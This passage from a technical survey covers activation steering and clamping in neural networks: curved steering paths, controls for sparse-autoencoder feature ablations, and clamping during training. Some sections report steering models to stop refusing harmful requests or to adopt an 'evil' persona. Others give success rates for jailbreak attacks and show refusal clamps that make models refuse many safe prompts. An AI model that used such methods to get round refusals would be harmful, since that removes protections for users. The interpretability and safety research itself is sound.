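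Their experiments provide some indirect evidence. They steered three small chat models to stop refusing harmful requests or to adopt an "evil" persona, then used an algorithm to try to recover a prompt from the resulting activations. The algorithm works one position at a time, trying every token in the vocabulary and keeping the one whose activation matches. It always recovered the original prompt from natural activations, but always failed at the first token on steered ones. When the researchers accepted the closest token instead of an exact match, they usually got the original prompt back, and the models responded to it normally. So the steered activations were usually still closer to those of the original prompt than to those of the alternatives the algorithm tried.

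They also preceded a new request with up to 64 examples of a model complying with harmful requests. With enough examples the model often complied, as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. The distance is measured over the whole activation vector, so part of it may come from the long prompt rather than refusal. Still, the result suggests that the same behaviour can arise from quite different internal states.

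A clamp that produces some behaviour is not evidence that a user could produce it with text. Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 92.8% of harmful requests when the researchers made its reply start with "Here", and with 99% under steering. In a version trained to resist internal disturbances, forcing the opening word never worked, but steering still succeeded 91% of the time.

### Following a curved path

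If natural activations lie along a curve, a straight line between two of them passes through points where none occur. Suppose the days of the week were evenly spaced on a circle. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday would be 22% of the radius from the centre, far from every day, even though each of its coordinates would lie between those of Monday and Thursday.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found nearly this arrangement in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer-28 activations across questions with the same answer. The seven averages formed a loop in the order of the week. The averages for months also formed a loop, while those for letters and people's ages lay on open curves. They fitted a smooth curve through each set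 of averages, using the 64 main axes of variation.

They then replaced the model's activation with points along two paths from one answer to another, such as from Tuesday to Friday. One path followed the fitted curve and the other was a straight line. Each had 50 points, and they averaged the results over 16 prompts. On the curved path, probability passed smoothly from each day to the next. On the straight path, it tended to jump between days that aren't neighbours, and around the midpoint unrelated words were sometimes more likely than any single day.

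To measure how natural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's ordinary output probabilities. They measured how far the outputs strayed from this curve over the course of each path:

| Task | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The outputs strayed about 2.8 times as far on the straight paths. The researchers also searched for activations that would make the outputs follow their natural curve. The paths they found resembled the fitted activation curve more closely than a straight line did. The match was weakest for ages, with a resemblance score (R²) of 0.47, compared with 0.24 for the straight line. For the other three tasks, the score was between 0.75 and 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42.

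The pattern held in two further settings. In the first, a prompt assigned words to positions on a grid, and the model had to infer the layout from a random walk. Moving the activations along the fitted surface shifted the model's predictions along one axis of the grid without changing the other. In the second, a small network predicted video frames of a car in a valley. When the activations moved along a straight path, the car blurred midway and then jumped to its destination, but when they followed the curved path, it drove smoothly up the hill.

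These results are good evidence that straight-line edits can pass through states the model handles badly. They don't prove that every point on the curve is natural, because the curve runs through averages and no question has an answer halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. A sudden jump in the output is weak evidence by itself, because activation plateaus can also produce jumps.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) show that the straight path can change a second property. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model learned to predict numbers with the same mean and spread. When they steered it in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700, the predictions around 500 were spread much too widely. Following the curve kept the spread closer to its original value.

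The model also predicts a large spread when the numbers in a real list switch from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700. The straight path may therefore lead to something like a natural state of uncertainty, though not one that occurs for lists with a single mean. Whether an activation counts as natural depends on which inputs are in the comparison.

To follow a curve, a researcher has to know a lot about the concept beforehand. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) point out in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* that to use the method of Wurgaft and colleagues, a researcher must have activations labelled by answer and know the order of the answers and whether the sequence loops back to its start. These requirements are easy to meet for weekdays but not for refusal or flattery, which Wurgaft and colleagues leave to future work.

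Oozeer and colleagues train a network to learn the geometry from the model's output probabilities. Their method needs no labelled prompts or known order, but it still requires a list of the possible answers. Their paths reached the intended answer in all four tasks. The outputs along the way were more natural than those of the earlier methods for weekdays and months, but less natural for letters and ages, which have more possible answers.

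Another method, from *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026), needs only two groups of activations. It maps activations into a space that includes products of their entries, steers in a straight line there and maps the result back, which gives a curved path in the original space. On synthetic data, its advantage over ordinary steering was clearest when the curvature was high.

They also estimated how curved the activation space is for four concepts by comparing distances along a learned surface with straight-line distances. The ratio was often well above 1 and differed between concepts such as power-seeking and willingness to be corrected. It may overstate the curvature, because their method is designed to lengthen distances where the learned surface is uncertain. Still, the results suggest that a straight-line clamp may be reasonable for one concept and poor for another.

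### Checks for a clamping experiment

Most experiments clamp a single direction and have no curve to follow. A researcher can still look for signs of an unnatural state, and the small network of Grant and colleagues is a convenient place to compare the checks, since the pathways are known:

| Check | Case 1 (hidden pathway) | Case 2 (natural pathway) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation (1 between natural activations) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
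| Score after projection onto the convex hull | 0 | 0 |
| Score with u₃ held at zero | 0 | 0.25 |
| Score after half of the edit | 0 | 0.125 |

One check is to measure the distance from each clamped activation to the nearest activation in a large natural sample from the same layer, and compare these distances with those for natural activations that aren't in the sample. The sample should include activations from the kind of inputs the clamp is meant to imitate, but leave out the clean run of the same prompt.

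A larger than normal distance to the nearest natural activation suggests that the clamped state wouldn't occur naturally, but a normal distance is only weak evidence that it would. In the small network, both edited activations are closer to a natural one than the natural ones are to each other. In a real model, activations differ in so many ways that a clamp may barely change the distance. For example, if the nearest natural activation is 30 away and the clamp adds 10 in a perpendicular direction, the distance rises only to 31.6.

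It helps to check the clamped component separately, for example by fitting a regression that predicts it from the rest of the vector in unclamped runs. If the regression predicts 2 at some token, with a typical error of 1, then a clamp at 5 is unusual at that token even if 5 is common elsewhere.

**Neurons active only under the clamp.** A researcher can record the range of each later neuron's activation on natural inputs, then list the neurons that leave their range under the clamp. Some neurons will leave their recorded range on any new input, so the researcher should compare the count with that for unclamped inputs outside the sample. The next step is to repeat the clamp while holding the listed neurons at their clean values. In the small network, this removes the flip in case 1 and leaves the one in case 2 intact. Projection onto the convex hull doesn't do both. If the effect persists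 in a real model, it doesn't depend on the listed neurons. If it disappears, they are candidates for a hidden pathway, though a rare natural input might also activate them.

One check is to move the clamped value away from the clean value in small steps. In case 2 the score rises in proportion to the size of the edit from the start, whereas in case 1 it stays at zero until the edit reaches two thirds of its full size. An effect that begins close to the clean value is less likely to depend on an unnatural state. A late start is harder to interpret, since natural pathways can have thresholds too.

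*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to favour small edits in larger models. Xu and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B and measured how strongly each model preferred an answer expressing a concept over a matched answer expressing its opposite, and how much probability it gave to the two answers together. The preference at first grew almost in proportion to the steering strength. The total probability was highest near zero strength and fell as the steering became stronger in either direction. Xu and colleagues attribute the fall to activations leaving the natural set, but they assume this when deriving the formula they fit to their curves, so the good fit doesn't establish the cause.

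A researcher can repeat the clamp on prompts that differ in topic, format and length from those used to choose it, and look for changes other than the intended one. Grant and colleagues also propose a way to test the unnatural part of an edit separately. The researcher finds the natural activations closest to the edited one, fits a flat surface through them and projects the edited activation onto it. They then add the part that the projection removed to many other natural activations. If the output changes noticeably for any of them, the removed part isn't harmless. In the small network, this test flags both cases, since u₁ in case 2 also depends on an unusual fourth entry. Testing a finite set of contexts can't rule out an effect that appears only in others, so a report should describe the contexts tested.

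## Testing that the effect belongs to the chosen feature

The chosen feature may not be responsible for a clamp's effect on the output, even if the effect persists when the norm is restored and the clamped activation is close to natural ones. Any disturbance of similar size might have had the same effect. The feature might represent something other than its label, or its direction might overlap with that of the feature that is responsible. The effect might also depend on the dictionary, which is the set of features a particular SAE learned. Each of these explanations needs its own control.

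### A matched control in a medical model

In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) studied whether rewording a question changes a model's answer. They asked MedGemma 4B, a Google model that reads medical images, yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then reworded the questions and asked again. At least one rewording changed the answer for 15.6% of 4,407 questions about X-rays from a Boston hospital.

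Feature 3818, an SAE feature in layer 17, was far more active on formal wordings such as "Is there evidence of X?" than on casual ones such as "Can you see X?". The researchers clamped it to zero on every input. As a control, they did the same to feature 11042, whose mean activation was 289, compared with 302 for feature 3818.

| Measure | No clamp | Feature 3818 at zero | Control feature at zero |
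|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where a rewording changes the answer | 15.6% | 10.8% | 15.4% |
| Accuracy | 78.2% | 76.9% | 78.1% |
| Same answer when a blank image replaces the X-ray | 66.4% | 63.1% | 66.3% |
| Different answer when shown another patient's X-ray | 30.8% | 32.4% | 30.9% |

Clamping feature 3818 reduced the frequency of changed answers by 31%, while the control had no significant effect on any measure. The last two rows measure how much the model relies on the image, which matters because a model that always answered "no" would never change its answer. The clamped model relied slightly more on the image than before.

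If the two decoder directions have the same length, the two edits are about equal in size on average, because the features have similar mean activations. The control therefore counts against the idea that removing any feature of this strength would steady the answers.

The match doesn't account for decoder direction, and feature 11042 may point in a direction to which later layers barely respond. A closer match would also have a similar average effect on the logits, or a similar collateral spread. The match doesn't account for firing frequency either. A feature with an activation of 289 on every question has the same mean as one with an activation of 578 on half of them and 0 on the rest.

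A more serious problem is that the researchers chose feature 11042 as the control partly because its activation didn't predict changed answers. An answer changes when the model treats two wordings differently. If feature 3818 is at 20 on the casual wording and 320 on the formal one, clamping it to zero removes a difference of 300. But if feature 11042 is near 289 on both wordings, clamping it subtracts nearly the same vector from both and leaves the difference between them intact, so it could hardly have made the answers more consistent.

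A stricter control would be a feature that also changes by about 300 between the wordings, but for an unrelated reason. Clamping such a feature might also have had an effect, because in the paper, clamping any one of the five features whose activations changed most between wordings reduced changed answers by 18% to 31%. Feature 3818 had the largest effect of the five, but part of that effect may come from removing a large difference between the wordings, whichever feature it occurs in. However, a feature's ability to predict changed answers did not guarantee that clamping it would have a large effect. When the researchers clamped the five next-best predictors together, the rate of changed answers fell only to 14.1%.

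A control that uses different inputs can also involve a smaller edit. In 158 cases where the answer had changed between two wordings, the researchers subtracted only the feature's change. This shifted the balance between "yes" and "no" by an average of 1.31 logits, compared with 0.03 in 158 cases where the answer had stayed the same. But the size of the edit depends on how much the feature changed, which was probably less in the stable cases. A fairer comparison would use stable cases in which the feature changed just as much.

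### When a random feature has a large effect

A control can also reveal that an intervention is far more disruptive than it seemed. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the Qwen3 chat models and added one feature's direction to the residual stream to make the models refuse requests. They repeated this with a random feature. These are the refusal rates for unsafe prompts:

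| Model | Prompts | No steering | Random feature | Refusal feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | WildGuard | 26.3% | 0.9% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Mixed set | 41.7% | 0.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | XSTest | 68.5% | 2.3% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Mixed set | 76.0% | 1.2% | 93.0% |

On the mixed set, the refusal feature raised Qwen3-4B's refusal rate by 17 percentage points, while the random feature lowered it by 75. Because the random feature did not raise refusals, the control still supports the claim that the refusal feature raises them. It would not support a claim that some other feature lowers them. Without this control, someone who steered with a supposed "compliance feature" and saw refusals disappear would not know that an arbitrary feature could do the same.

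The random feature probably damaged the model instead of making it compliant. He and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so nonsense counted as compliance. When they increased the strength of the refusal feature itself, refusals of unsafe prompts rose, peaked and then fell almost to zero as well.

If clamping a random feature has a large effect, it makes sense to lower the strength until several random features leave the behaviour close to its clean rate, and then test the chosen feature again. If the chosen feature no longer has an effect, there is little reason to attribute the original effect to it. If only a strong intervention works, its result should be compared with the range of results from random features as well as with the clean run. For example, if clamping the chosen feature raises some behaviour from 20% to 60%,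 but clamping random features raises it to between 45% and 65%, the 40-point rise is almost no evidence that the effect is specific to the chosen feature.

### What a refusal clamp costs

O'Brien and colleagues found both a specific and a general effect when they clamped a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini. They measured refusals on WildGuard, whose unsafe prompts often have a disguised purpose, and general ability on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The last column shows the result of also clamping a second refusal feature.

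| Measure | No clamp | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 | Two features at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 98.8% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 90.3% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 26.0% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 8.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% | 53.2% |

The clamp made the model refuse more without making it better at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones. The gap between the refusal rates for unsafe and safe prompts was 52 percentage points without a clamp, 50 with a clamp value of 10, and 28 with a value of 12. With two features clamped, the gap was 9 points, and the MMLU score was close to 25%, the expected score from guessing among four options.

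The researchers found no refusals among the clamped model's benchmark answers, so refusals didn't cause the loss in accuracy. On MMLU, the model answered C much more often than any other option. To test whether the loss was specific to the refusal feature, the researchers clamped a feature linked to Western philosophy instead. The model's output then included the claim that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In some settings, this clamp lowered accuracy even more than clamping the refusal feature did, so the loss is not specific to refusal.

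The rise in refusals depends more on which feature is clamped. To find refusal features, the researchers took features that were active while the model declined to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, and clamped each of them to 12. Several, but not all, made the model refuse more. Strong clamping may therefore do general damage whichever feature is clamped, but increase refusals only with some features.

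Clamping at lower values reduced benchmark scores less. One type of attack appends an optimised string of characters to the prompt. Clamping two refusal features at 4 reduced its success rate from 53.8% to 13.0%, while the MMLU score fell by three points and the GSM8K score rose by two. In another attack, a second language model keeps rewriting the request. Clamping one feature at 4 reduced that attack's success rate only from 91.4% to 86.9%, whereas clamping at 12 reduced it to 10.0%. Clamping also lowered benchmark scores in Llama 3.1 8B, where a clamp that raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 59.8% to 80.0% lowered the MMLU score from 68.0% to 59.1%.

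Results since then have been mixed. The refusal feature from He and colleagues also raised Qwen3-4B's refusals of safe prompts from 3.2% to 51.6% on XSTest, whose safe prompts resemble unsafe ones. Clamping feature 3818 to zero in MedGemma lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points, and the cap on the Assistant Axis reduced harmful responses without lowering benchmark scores. These interventions differ in model, direction, strength and the share of tokens they change, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. O'Brien and colleagues suggest clamping only when a separate classifier flags the prompt, which would avoid the side effects on most safe prompts but wouldn't remove their cause.

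### Checking the label and its neighbours

Even if only the chosen feature has the effect, its label may be wrong. Sadanandan and Behzadan interpret feature 3818 as a response to formal language. To rule out that it simply detects words such as "evidence", they compared questions that share a word but differ in tone:

| Question | Activation of feature 3818 |
|---|---|
| "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" | 342 |
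| "Any evidence of X here?" | 68 |
| "Is cardiomegaly present?" | 312 |
| "Big heart?" | 23 |

This rules out a detector for the word "evidence". But both questions with high activations begin with "Is", and neither of the others does. The other published examples follow the same pattern: "Is there evidence of X?" and "Is X present?" have high activations, while "Can you see X?" and "Does this show X?" have low ones. So these examples fit both a feature for formal language and one for questions that open with "Is". Testing a casual question such as "Is the heart kind of big?" would help separate the two.

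The clamp's effect on different kinds of rewording gives the label some support. The clamp reduced changed answers by 35% when the rewording changed the tone, compared with 19% when the rewording only replaced a word with a synonym. It reduced them by 38% for changes such as "Is there X?" to "Can X be identified?", which also alter the opening word. If the label were wrong, the clamp would still improve consistency, but researchers would expect it to work on the wrong questions.

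The effect may also come from a neighbouring feature. In the earlier example of two directions dᵢ and dⱼ with a cosine similarity of 0.4, raising feature i by 3 also moves the activation by 1.2 along dⱼ. A researcher can test this by splitting the edit in two. One run adds only 1.2dⱼ, and another adds the remainder, 3dᵢ − 1.2dⱼ, which has a length of about 2.75. If adding 1.2dⱼ produces most of the effect and adding the longer remainder produces little, the effect comes mainly from the overlap.

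### The reconstruction baseline

Reconstruction error can make a feature look more important than it is. Suppose the correct answer has a logit of 10.0 in the clean run, 9.2 with the reconstruction, and 9.1 with the reconstruction minus one feature. The logit drops by 0.9 from the clean run to the last run, but removing the feature causes only 0.1 of that drop. Reconstruction error causes the other 0.8.

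One way to avoid this mistake is to compare two reconstructions, one with the feature and one without. The other is to add the error term back, as in the standard clamping procedure. Hoang and colleagues compared reconstructions when studying a feature's effects across contexts, and added the error term back when measuring accuracy. Both methods make the same edit, but the first starts from the reconstruction x̂ and the second from the original activation x, so later layers may respond differently. When the reconstruction error is large, adding the error term back is safer because the edit starts from an activation the network actually produced.

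Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, used the SAE's reconstruction as a baseline in an experiment on an image classifier that distinguishes 70 families of aircraft. The SAE had 8,192 features and explained 99.78% of the variance in the classifier's final feature map, a 7 × 7 grid. Sharma chose eight features that seemed to respond to parts such as landing gear or cabin windows, and set each to zero on the 50 image patches where it was most active.

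| Intervention | Fall in the right class's logit | Same for a random control | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature at zero in one position | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Feature at zero in all 49 positions | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Blurring the patch and its neighbours in the image | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22% |

Removing features has such small effects that a modest reconstruction error could have hidden them. Comparison with the baseline shows that the effects come from the removal rather than from the SAE's reconstruction error. Removing a feature at a single position can only have a small effect, because the classifier averages over all 49 positions before producing its output.

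The random control for removing features is less convincing. Most SAE features are inactive on any given input, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. Sharma doesn't report whether the random features were active on these images. If they weren't, removing them couldn't have had any effect. When the clamp sets a feature to zero, the control feature has to be active at the same positions as the chosen one.

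Blurring had a much larger effect, but it removes everything visible in that part of the image. The comparison suggests that the classifier uses these regions and that no single feature carries most of the information in them.

### Repeating the ablation with another dictionary

The reconstruction baseline controls for the SAE's error but does not test whether its features are valid. Hoang and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs with frozen random weights were about as good for causal editing as trained ones. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found features the network uses.

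A stronger test is to train a second SAE on the same activations with a different random seed and check whether it has a feature with the same effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, did this for DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, sampled 128 features from each SAE, and paired them one to one with features in each of the other four so that the decoder directions matched as closely as possible.

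Li then removed each feature and, in a separate run, its partner. Let δ be the change in the network's output from removing the original feature and δ′ the change from removing its partner. The output error is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²,

where the sums run over the test images. Identical effects give an error of 0, and a partner whose removal does nothing gives an error of 1. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two effects is at most half as large as the original effect.

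| Setting | Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | Features that pass with all four partners, of 640 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 50 (8%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 (33%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller SAEs | 1,790 (70%) | 368 (58%) |

None of the 3,200 control pairs in each setting passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions. None of the 4,608 control pairs passed when Li shuffled the partners among trained features. The ablations that carry over are therefore very unlikely to do so by chance.

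Similar directions aren't enough for a pair to pass. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 512 pairs had cosine similarities above 0.7 for both their decoder and their encoder directions, yet 208 of them failed. Two features can add the same direction but do so in different parts of an image. Li measures the disagreement at the edited layer as

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of the features' activations across image positions, and r is the ratio of their overall activation strengths. Suppose c is 0.98 and r is 1. If ρ is 0.95, the error is 2 − 2 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.14, and if ρ is 0.6, it is 0.82. With the same limit of 0.25, this measure wrongly predicted the outcome for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. One of its mistakes recurred on new images, where a pair with an error of 0.18 at the edited layer had an output error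 of 0.45, so later layers can still separate two edits that look alike.

Few features seem to fail because the second SAE splits them into several. When Li fitted a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features to the original feature's contribution, the number of passes rose only slightly, to 345, 1,104 and 1,852. The size of the dictionary seems to matter more. In a preliminary test on layer 11 of DINOv2, 41% of pairs passed with SAEs twice as large, compared with 70% at the original size.

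Sadanandan and Behzadan expect other SAEs to contain a feature with the same role as 3818, but they didn't test this. Li's results make it hard to assume, though they come from image networks and may not apply to language models. If an ablation's effect can't be reproduced with another SAE, the original effect on the network is still real, but it is doubtful that the feature is a unit in the network itself. If the effect can be reproduced, it could still reflect something the SAEs share, such as their architecture or training data.

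### The order of controls

It is sensible to begin with the cheapest control and move on to closer matches only if the effect survives.

| Control | What it shares with the clamp | What it rules out if it has little effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Length of the edit | Any push of this length would do |
| Difference between the activations of two random inputs | Length, and a direction along which real activations vary | Any push along natural variation would do |
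| Random feature from the same SAE | Length, and a direction from the same dictionary | Any feature direction would do |
| Matched feature | Also how often and how strongly the feature is active | Any feature this active would do |
| Neighbouring feature | Part of the direction or meaning | The effect belongs to the neighbour |

A random direction is a weak control because much of it may lie in dimensions where activations hardly vary. If a layer has 2,000 dimensions but its activations vary almost entirely within 100 of them, a random direction has on average only 5% of its squared length in those 100. Nearly all of the difference between two real activations lies there. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used differences between activations on random texts as a control in their experiments on plateaus.

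Random directions may also fail to match the change in norm. The earlier vector has a norm of 31.6 and a component of 10 along the clamped feature, so clamping that component to zero shortens the vector to 30.0. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to the vector, so adding a vector of length 10 along it increases the norm to about 33.2. The two edits have the same length but change the scaling in the next normalisation layer in opposite directions. To match an ablation, the control has to remove a component the vector already has.

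When a feature is clamped to a high value, the control feature's edit should match it in size, measured as the change in activation, c − fᵢ, times the length of the feature's decoder direction. Using the same clamp value c for both features isn't enough, because the size of each edit also depends on the feature's clean activation, fᵢ.

### How many controls, and on which inputs

One control gives little information about how much features differ from one another. If the chosen feature were no different from its N controls, it would have the largest effect with probability 1/(N + 1), which is 50% with one control and 5% with 19. Sadanandan and Behzadan report a p-value below 0.001 for feature 3818, but that value reflects variation between questions. They used only one matched feature, so they couldn't estimate the variation between features.

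Hoang and colleagues ran 12 tests, each with 20 control sets of features matched to the selected ones for how often and how strongly they were active. In one copying task, removing five selected features lowered accuracy from 100% to 95.7%. Removing a control set instead lowered it to 98.3% on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points. The selected features therefore had a specific effect, although removing a similar set caused about 40% as much loss on average. Across the 12 tests, the average loss from removing a control set ranged from 1.3 to 7.9 points.

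The calculation with N controls assumes that the researcher chose the feature before looking at the test data. A search through thousands of features will find some that work well by luck on the prompts used for the search, much as the neurons in the 17-model study looked far more selective on the data used to pick them than on new data. O'Brien and colleagues chose their feature on a sample of 250 WildGuard questions and their clamp values from results on WildGuard and XSTest, so their scores on those sets may be somewhat flattering. Better evidence comes from a test that played no part in the choice, in which an attacker steers a conversation towards a harmful request over up to ten turns. The attack succeeded 55.9% of the time without a clamp, 42.7% with a clamp at 10 and 32.6% at 12. (A system prompt asking the model to consider safety brought it down to 29.4% and cost less than one point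 on MMLU.)

Sadanandan and Behzadan found feature 3818 by studying changed answers on the Boston X-rays. On X-rays from a Spanish hospital, clamping it lowered the rate of changed answers from 42.4% to 33.8%, while clamping a control feature left the rate at 42.2%. The relative reduction was smaller than in Boston (20% instead of 31%), but the absolute reduction was larger, so the effect isn't an artifact of the Boston data.

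Li separated the steps more strictly, using one set of images to train the SAEs, another to make predictions, a third to score them and a fourth to repeat the scoring. Li also decided on three comparisons before measuring the main settings. In one, Li checked whether the output test's results on two halves of the images agreed with each other clearly more often than a simple rule based on cosine similarities agreed with the test. In the first scoring, one setting met this criterion by a single pair out of 2,560. That result could easily have been mistaken for a finding, but no setting met the criterion when Li repeated the scoring on the fresh images.

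Coherence should be scored separately from the behaviour, in the control runs as well as in the runs that clamp the chosen feature. A judge can rate each reply once for whether it shows the behaviour and once for whether it is a sensible response to the prompt. In the Qwen3 experiment, this would have shown whether the random feature made the models comply or just produce incoherent text. The behaviour is best reported as a share of all replies as well as of the coherent ones. If only 30% of replies are coherent under a clamp, they may be the replies to the easiest prompts, and a high rate of the behaviour among them may not hold for the other prompts.

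## Clamping during training

If a network trains with a clamp in place, its weights adjust to the clamp, and the network may behave differently even after the researcher removes it. Engineers limit the size of activations to keep training stable, regardless of what the activations represent. Alignment researchers add, hold or remove a meaningful direction to influence what the network learns.

### How a clamp changes the training signal

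Gradient descent computes how the loss would change with each activation and uses this gradient to update the weights that produced the activation. If a bound replaces x with min(x, 10), the gradient passes back through the bound when x is below 10 but becomes zero when x is above 10, because small changes in x no longer affect the output. An activation of 50 therefore receives no gradient that would lower it at that token, though gradients from other tokens may still change the weights that produced it.

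Clamping activations along a unit vector v blocks only the gradient's component along v. If g is the gradient at the clamped vector, earlier layers receive g − (g·v)v. For example, if g = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), they receive (0.64, −0.48), which is perpendicular to v.

Adding a multiple of v blocks nothing, but it changes the signal because later layers receive a different value. Suppose a component starts at 2 and the training data call for 5, so that the loss is ½(z − 5)², where z is the value later layers receive. Gradient descent then pushes the component in proportion to 5 − z, unless a clamp blocks the push. If nothing else in the network changes, training has these results:

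| Intervention during training | z at the start | Initial push on the component | Component once the intervention is lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | +3 | 5 |
| Add 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Add 5 | 7 | −2 | 0 |
| Subtract 3 | −1 | +6 | 8 |
| Clamp to 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Clamp to 0 | 0 | 0 (blocked) | 2 |

Adding 3 brings the component to the value that fits the data, so the network doesn't learn to produce that value itself. Adding 5 overshoots, so the network learns to produce a smaller component than it started with. Subtracting makes the network learn a larger component than it would in ordinary training. Both clamps leave the component the network produces at 2, but under the clamp to 0, the loss stays at 12.5 unless other parts of the network change. Other directions may then take over the component's function.

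### Bounds on activation size

Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, used a clamp in Online Normalization, a method that normalises activations with moving averages of their statistics. Errors in these averages can compound from layer to layer and make the activations grow exponentially. Cerebras first corrected for this by dividing each activation vector by its root mean square, then tried clamping every activation to a fixed range instead. Normalised activations rarely lie more than a few standard deviations from zero, so the clamp should act only when the averages are badly wrong.

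ResNet-50, an image classifier, reached 76.3% accuracy with either correction in a single training run. Cerebras then removed the clamp from the trained network, and validation performance was identical. The clamp had probably become inactive by then, since the errors in the averages shrink as the learning rate falls. This is good evidence that the finished network didn't depend on the clamp, but the comparison covers only loss and accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the network learned the same features as it would have with the other correction.

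Many recent language models have a similar problem with outliers in their MLP layers. In the common SwiGLU design, each neuron multiplies a linear component by a gate, and for large positive inputs the gate's output is about equal to its input. *PowLU* (2026) traces outliers to this product, which grows quadratically when both parts are large. If both are 30, the neuron produces about 900. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes keeping the linear component between −10 and 10 and capping the gate at 10 throughout training, which limits the product to about 100. According to the report, this eliminated outliers and helped to stabilise training without harming performance. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes clipping activations instead of weights in another open model, because SwiGLU can produce huge outputs even when the weights stay small.

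No study appears to have compared the features of language models trained with and without such a bound. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026) come closest in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, where they measure how models use their gates. They replaced the SwiGLU gate with one whose output peaks at an input of about 0.88 and then falls towards zero. They trained models of 9 and 30 million parameters with each gate, using three seeds per size. The final loss differed by only about 0.1%, and was lower with the new gate at 9 million parameters but higher at 30 million.

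Capping the gates of already trained SwiGLU models did more harm, raising the loss by 0.6% in the smaller models and 3.4% in the larger ones. The comparison isn't exact because the cap and the new gate are different functions, but it suggests that a network can adapt during training to a bound that would damage it if imposed afterwards.

In the models with the new gate, some gate inputs still fell beyond the peak. At 30 million parameters, these made up 4.0% of gate inputs, compared with 5.0% in SwiGLU models, but they contributed 8% of the squared gate output, compared with 51%. Ge and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned to use their gates differently. However, much of the drop in output share follows from the shape of the gate, because large inputs can no longer produce large outputs.

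Bounding the residual stream is riskier. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 2 billion parameters whose largest activations normally reached about 6,000. With a cap of 100 or lower, training diverged. With a cap of 1,000, the loss spiked often and ended at 1.970 instead of 1.964.

They argue that the network uses outliers to control the scale of the other entries, through the divisor in the next normalisation layer. The layer's learned weight for the outlier entry can be as low as 0.006, compared with an average of about 1, so the outlier itself adds little to the output. On this account, the network needs the change in scale that confounds a clamp at inference.

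When Qiu and colleagues gave the attention layers a learned gate that could do the rescaling directly, training converged even with a cap of 10. The final loss was 0.003 higher than with the gate and no cap. Confirming a difference that small would take repeated runs, since the loss of the 30-million-parameter models with the closed gate varied by about 0.004 between seeds.

### When a function outlives its usual carrier

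An experiment by Sun and colleagues shows how a network can stop using certain activations while preserving their function. Massive activations concentrate attention on the tokens that carry them, and those tokens add nearly the same vector to the attention output at every position. The researchers suspected that the network needed this nearly constant vector and had no better way to produce it.

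Three versions of GPT-2 were trained: a standard one, one with an extra token at the start of every text, and one with an additional learned key and value in every attention head. The learned key and value work like a token that is always available but isn't part of the text. Suppose a head gives four real tokens a score of 0 and the learned key a score of 3. The learned value receives e³/(e³ + 4) = 83% of the attention, so the head's output is mostly constant.

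All three models performed equally well at convergence, but massive activations disappeared only in the version with learned keys and values, even though no clamp was used. The new parameters most likely took over their function. To test this, a researcher could set the learned values to zero in the trained model and check whether it fails as badly as an ordinary model does without its massive activations.

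Owen and colleagues tried the remedy in a LLaMA-style model with a billion parameters and concluded that it works in some models but not others. Pairing it with a method that rescales the weights during training reduced massive activations while preserving performance.

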